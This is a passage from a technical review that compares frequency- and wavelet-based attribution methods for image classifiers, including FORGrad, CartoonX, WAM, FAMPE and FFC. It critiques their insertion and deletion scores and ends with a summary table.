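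### Do these scores favour smooth maps?

FORGrad makes maps smoother, so a test that favored smoothness in itself would give FORGrad higher scores. To check for this bias, Muzellec and colleagues made 1,000 random maps that each had a single soft blob and another 1,000 with the blob's pixels scattered over the image.

| | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 |
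| Random scattered pixels | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 |
| Saliency | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 |

They conclude that faithfulness has no apparent bias, but the two halves of the score seem to respond differently. Deleting random pixels damages the prediction almost as quickly as deleting the pixels that saliency ranks highest, probably because holes all over a photograph make every object harder to recognize. Insertion slightly favours the blob.

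A second control replaced the zero baseline with random noise and showed a similar split. For the ResNet, filtering improved insertion for six of the seven methods and left the seventh unchanged, but it made deletion slightly worse for five. Saliency's insertion score, for example, rose from 0.27 to 0.37, while its deletion score worsened from 0.08 to 0.09. So the improvement came almost entirely from insertion, where a smooth map restores connected regions that the network can recognize. The baseline also affected the size of the improvement. SmoothGrad gained 0.14 with the original baseline but only 0.03 with noise.

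The random maps also don't test whether blurring helps a map that is already roughly right, which is the most relevant question. Unlike a blurred saliency map, a random blob usually misses the object. A better control would be an equally smooth blob in the middle of every photograph, where the object tends to be. If this blob scored nearly as well as FORGrad, much of the improvement would have little to do with the network.

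### Is the grain noise?

Muzellec and colleagues regard the high frequencies in a gradient as noise. They mainly argue that a gradient with these frequencies filtered out predicts how the network's output responds to a small change in the image almost as well as the full gradient. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They attribute the high frequencies to sharp changes in the network's output, and warn that a smoother explanation map may describe a smoother network than the actual one.

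To test this, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero. They summarized each gradient map by its expected frequency, the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by their power. For a small convolutional network, the expected frequency was 0.390 in the paper's units with the ordinary ReLU and 0.202 with a rounded version. The grain is therefore a real property of the network, and changing the activation function can reduce it without filtering the explanation.

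Mehrpanah and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by the "explanation gap", the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the plain gradient. The gap was 0.104 for SmoothGrad and 0.097 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary ReLU network, and fell to 0.005 and 0.025 on the rounded version. But the gap compares only power spectra, which don't change when a map is moved sideways and wraps around at the edges. They list this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but it is a serious weakness for locating evidence, because moving a map from the zebra to the grass could leave its gap at zero.

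The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish changing a pixel slightly from removing it. In the pooling example, the first window contains 5 and 4 and outputs 5. The gradient gives all the credit to the 5, which is correct for tiny changes. But if we replace the 5 with zero, the output only falls to 4. The Shapley value, which averages each pixel's contribution over both orders of adding them, gives the pixels credits of 3 and 2. Multiplying the pixels by the raw gradient gives 5 and 0, while multiplying them by a gradient blurred to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 2.5 and 2. The blurred gradient is wrong as a derivative but closer to the effect of removing pixels, which insertion and deletion measure.

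*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) uses "frequency" differently, to mean how rapidly the output rises and falls as a single pixel gets brighter. Differentiating a wave $\sin(2\pi\omega x)$ multiplies its height by $2\pi\omega$, so a gradient exaggerates rapid variation. SmoothGrad's noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies the height by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$. Together, the two effects favour frequencies near $1/(2\pi\sigma)$, so doubling the noise halves the favoured frequency. This helps explain why SmoothGrad can give different maps for the same prediction at different noise levels. The paper suggests averaging squared gradients over many noise levels. Its formula predicts that noise also suppresses rapid waves in the squared version, but this fails for a simple sine wave, because squares can't cancel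 and the average settles at half its maximum however strong the noise is.

### Finding the wavelets that preserve a prediction

Filtering a gradient produces one map, which doesn't show whether the evidence at a location is fine or coarse. Wavelets can keep this information because each coefficient describes a pattern of a particular size at a particular place, whereas a Fourier coefficient describes a wave that extends across the whole image.

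CartoonX, from *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), looks for a small set of wavelet coefficients that is enough to preserve the prediction. It gives every coefficient $h_i$ a mask value $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and replaces the unselected part with random noise $v$. The noise has the same mean and spread as the photograph's own coefficients at that scale. The method then solves

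$$\min_s\;\mathbb E_v\Big[d\big(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(\mathcal W^{-1}(s\odot h+(1-s)\odot v))\big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i s_i,$$

where $\Phi$ is the classifier, $\mathcal W^{-1}$ turns coefficients back into an image, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $d$ measures how far the output has moved. The second term penalizes large masks. CartoonX adjusts the mask by gradient descent, then multiplies it by the coefficients of a greyscale copy of the photograph and transforms the result back.

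Kolek and colleagues decided against using a generative network to fill in what the mask removes, although the result would look more realistic. Such a network might add a car under every traffic light, and the mask could then leave out the real car even if the classifier needed it. Random noise avoids this problem, but it makes the input less like the images the classifier was trained on.

The output is a simplified picture, with smooth areas and some sharp edges. It depends on the predicted class if $d$ compares that class's probability before and after. But it isn't an attribution map in the usual sense. Its brightness comes partly from the photograph, so a black stripe that the classifier needs can still appear black. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) also cautions that the method makes the mask sparse in wavelets, not in pixels. A single coarse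 wavelet can fill a large area of the picture, so a large visible area doesn't mean that the classifier needs all of its pixels.

Kolek and colleagues report that CartoonX changes the classifier's output less than other methods while keeping fewer coefficients. This is partly expected, since wavelets are used for image compression because a few of them can reproduce most of a photograph, which the same number of pixels can't do. The advantage may therefore come from the wavelets as much as from the choice of evidence.

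ShearletX applies the same idea to shearlets, which are elongated patterns at many angles and represent edges more efficiently than ordinary wavelets.

### Dividing the class score among wavelets

The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024) introduced in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, needs no search for a mask. It transforms the photograph into wavelet coefficients, passes them through the inverse transform and the classifier, and calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to each coefficient. One version averages these gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, as SmoothGrad does. The other uses integrated gradients, which for coefficients $z$ and a baseline $z_0$ gives

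$$(z-z_0)\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(\mathcal W^{-1}(z_0+t(z-z_0))\big)}{\partial z}\,dt .$$

For example, suppose a row of four pixels has the values 5, 3, 4 and 4, and the class score is $2(x_1-x_2)+x_3+x_4$, which equals 12. The score depends on contrast on the left and on brightness on the right. A simple Haar-type transform replaces each pair of pixels with its average and half its difference. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients multiplies each value by its gradient.

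| | Left pair | Right pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Contributions of the pixels | 10, −6 | 4, 4 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |
| Contribution of the average | 0 | 8 |
| Half the difference | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution of the difference | 4 | 0 |

Both sets of contributions add up to 12. The pixel version gives large values of opposite sign on the left, as if the second pixel were strong evidence against the class. The wavelet version gives a contribution of 4 from fine contrast on the left and 8 from coarse brightness on the right. WAM uses each coefficient's position to show where the evidence is and its level in the transform to show the scale. Summing the contributions at each position gives an ordinary heat map, and summing them at each scale shows how much the classifier uses coarse and fine patterns.

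The coarse part can lose its location, though. A second level of the transform replaces the two averages, 4 and 4, with an average of 4 for the whole row and a difference of 0. The whole contribution of 8 then goes to the row's average, although the classifier only uses the brightness on the right. The total is still correct, but the map no longer shows where this evidence is. The explanation therefore depends on the number of levels, even for the same classifier and photograph.

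Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an EfficientNet, another convolutional network.

| | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.148 | 0.140 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.129 | 0.119 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| WAM, noisy copies | 0.419 | 0.097 |
| WAM, integrated gradients | 0.447 | 0.049 |

WAM does much better on both tests. (The paper's separate faithfulness column gives 0.370 for the last method, although subtracting deletion from insertion gives 0.398.) Its large lead over SmoothGrad is puzzling because, if the wavelets are orthonormal, the gradient with respect to the coefficients is the wavelet transform of the pixel gradient and contains the same information. The improvement must then come from how WAM groups and ranks that information. Its coarse coefficients combine the gradient over large blocks of pixels,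 so part of the improvement may have the same source as FORGrad's.

These scores also aren't comparable with FORGrad's. Grad-CAM's faithfulness is 0.31 for the ResNet50V2 in one paper and 0.061 for the EfficientNet in the other. That gap is larger than most differences between methods within either set-up.

The scale profiles have some independent support. Kasmi and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 explanations and found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three ResNets trained to resist attacks did. Earlier experiments with filtered photographs had found the same pattern. This agreement supports the profile as an average over many images, but it doesn't test whether WAM locates the fine-scale evidence correctly.

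A more direct way to combine wavelets with Grad-CAM is to multiply the strength of the photograph's detail at each scale by an enlarged Grad-CAM map. The result depends on the class, but its sharpness comes from the photograph. If a classifier recognized zebras by their overall shape, their stripes would still be bright at the fine scales, because they are strong details in a region that Grad-CAM marks. A random search could then adjust the map to raise its insertion score, but insertion would no longer be an independent test.

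### Disturbing one band at a time

Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (FAMPE), disturb the frequencies of the photograph and record how the gradient responds. Their method builds on AttEXplore, which multiplies all frequencies by random noise. FAMPE treats the two bands separately:

$$x'=\mathcal F^{-1}\Big(\mathcal F(x+\text{noise})\cdot\big(\alpha\,M_{\text{low}}\,\xi_1+(1-\alpha)\,M_{\text{high}}\,\xi_2\big)\Big).$$

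$M_{\text{low}}$ and $M_{\text{high}}$ are smooth masks that select the bands, and $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are random multipliers with an average of 1. The boundary between the bands is the radius that contains 90% of the photograph's energy, excluding the zero-frequency component, so it differs between photographs. FAMPE averages the gradient of the classification loss over 20 disturbed copies, moves the photograph a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and multiplies the step by the gradient, pixel by pixel. It repeats this for 10 steps and adds up the products to get the heat map. The map depends on the class because the loss does, but it doesn't distinguish evidence at different scales.

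Yavari and colleagues call $\alpha$ a noise scaling factor, but in the printed formula it scales the whole band, not only the noise. The high band disappears at $\alpha=1$ and the low band at $\alpha=0$. Two of the networks give weak maps at $\alpha=1$. Yavari and colleagues attribute this to strong noise in the low band, but the missing high band could be just as important.

They tried eleven values of $\alpha$ on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the main results, they averaged the best insertion score from each photograph. The last row of the table instead uses the single value of $\alpha$ that gave each network its best average score.

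| Insertion score | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttEXplore | 0.424 | 0.349 | 0.288 | 0.465 |
| FAMPE, best $\alpha$ for each photograph | 0.480 | 0.390 | 0.329 | 0.574 |
| FAMPE, best single $\alpha$ | 0.422 | 0.325 | 0.280 | 0.521 |

With a single $\alpha$, FAMPE beats AttEXplore only on MaxViT-T, a network that combines convolution with attention. The main results use the best of eleven FAMPE scores for each photograph, but only one score for AttEXplore. Choosing the best score would raise FAMPE's average even if $\alpha$ made no systematic difference, so these results don't show that separating the bands improves the explanation in general.

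The ablation is more informative about the networks. Values of $\alpha$ below 0.4, which favour the high band, gave the best insertion score for 66% of photographs with MaxViT-T and 49% with Inception-v3. Four of the eleven values are below 0.4, so chance alone would give about 36%, which is almost exactly the figure for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Yavari and colleagues conclude that exploring high frequencies improves attributions. Their results support this for MaxViT-T and, less strongly, Inception-v3, but for the other two networks the average insertion score was highest at $\alpha=1$, which excludes the high band.

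### Scoring frequencies without locations

Fast Fourier Correlation (FFC), from *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models via Frequency-Domain Insights* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives a score to each frequency of the photograph instead of each pixel. It changes the photograph by gradient descent so that the classification loss falls, and then compares the spectra before and after. If $F$ is a frequency's original coefficient and $F'$ the new one, the score is

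$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}(F\,\overline{F'})}{|F|}-|F|=|F|+\frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}\big(F\,\overline{(F'-F)}\big)}{|F|}.$$

The left side is the printed formula, and the right side rearranges it. Liu and colleagues subtract $|F|$ to reduce the influence of a wave's strength, but the factor of 2 means that one $|F|$ remains. A wave of strength 10 that the network leaves unchanged scores 10, while a wave that the network strengthens from 1 to 3 scores only 5. The ranking therefore favours waves that were already strong in the photograph, unless the changes are large.

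The ablation on CIFAR-10 fits this. The summary score is higher when confidence falls quickly as important features are removed first, and slowly as unimportant ones are removed first. FFC scored 6.59 on a ResNet-18 and 6.76 on a VGG-16, while ranking the frequencies by energy alone, without using the network, scored 6.34 and 6.26. The second term seems to contribute, since the score rose as Liu and colleagues increased the size of the gradient step. They also trained a small network on artificial data with a known signal for each class, and FFC identified the right signal more than 90% of the time under moderate noise.

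Methods that rank pixels scored at most 3.00 on the same photographs, but this comparison is much less meaningful because Liu and colleagues deleted pixels for those methods and frequencies for FFC. Most of a photograph's energy is in a small share of its frequencies, so keeping the strongest 10% leaves a recognizable, slightly blurred picture, whereas keeping 10% of the pixels leaves patches or dots on a black background. This difference may also explain much of their finding that a vision transformer needs only 4% of the frequencies to classify 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

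Neither deleting frequencies nor blacking out pixels guarantees a neutral effect on the prediction, because the classifier receives an unusual image either way. Liu and colleagues argue that deleting frequencies is more principled, based on a sound mathematical distinction: setting a wave's strength to zero removes it, while a black pixel is still a pixel.

FFC also can't locate evidence by itself, since every wave covers the whole photograph. Transforming the highest-scoring waves back into an image shows the patterns they form together, but the brightness of that image at a given place doesn't measure how much that place contributes to the class score.

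### The methods side by side

| Method | What it filters or changes | Depends on the class? | Scale information | Cost per image | Quantitative tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVE | Final feature maps | No | None in the final map | One forward pass | None |
| FORGrad | Gradient of the class score | Yes, as far as the original method does | None in the final map | Little more than the original method, once the cut-off is chosen | Insertion, deletion and stability on three networks |
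| CartoonX | Wavelet coefficients of the photograph | Yes, through the prediction it preserves | In the mask, and partly visible in the picture | Many passes to optimize the mask | Change in output for a given number of coefficients |
| WAM | Wavelet coefficients of the photograph | Yes | A contribution for each scale and position | One backward pass, or several for the smoothed versions | Insertion and deletion, scale profiles of four ResNets |
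| FAMPE | Two frequency bands of the photograph | Yes | Only by comparing values of $\alpha$ | 200 gradients for each $\alpha$ | Insertion and deletion on four networks |
| FFC | Single frequencies of the photograph | Yes | A score for each frequency, but no location | One to five backward passes | Deletion of frequencies, artificial data with known signals |
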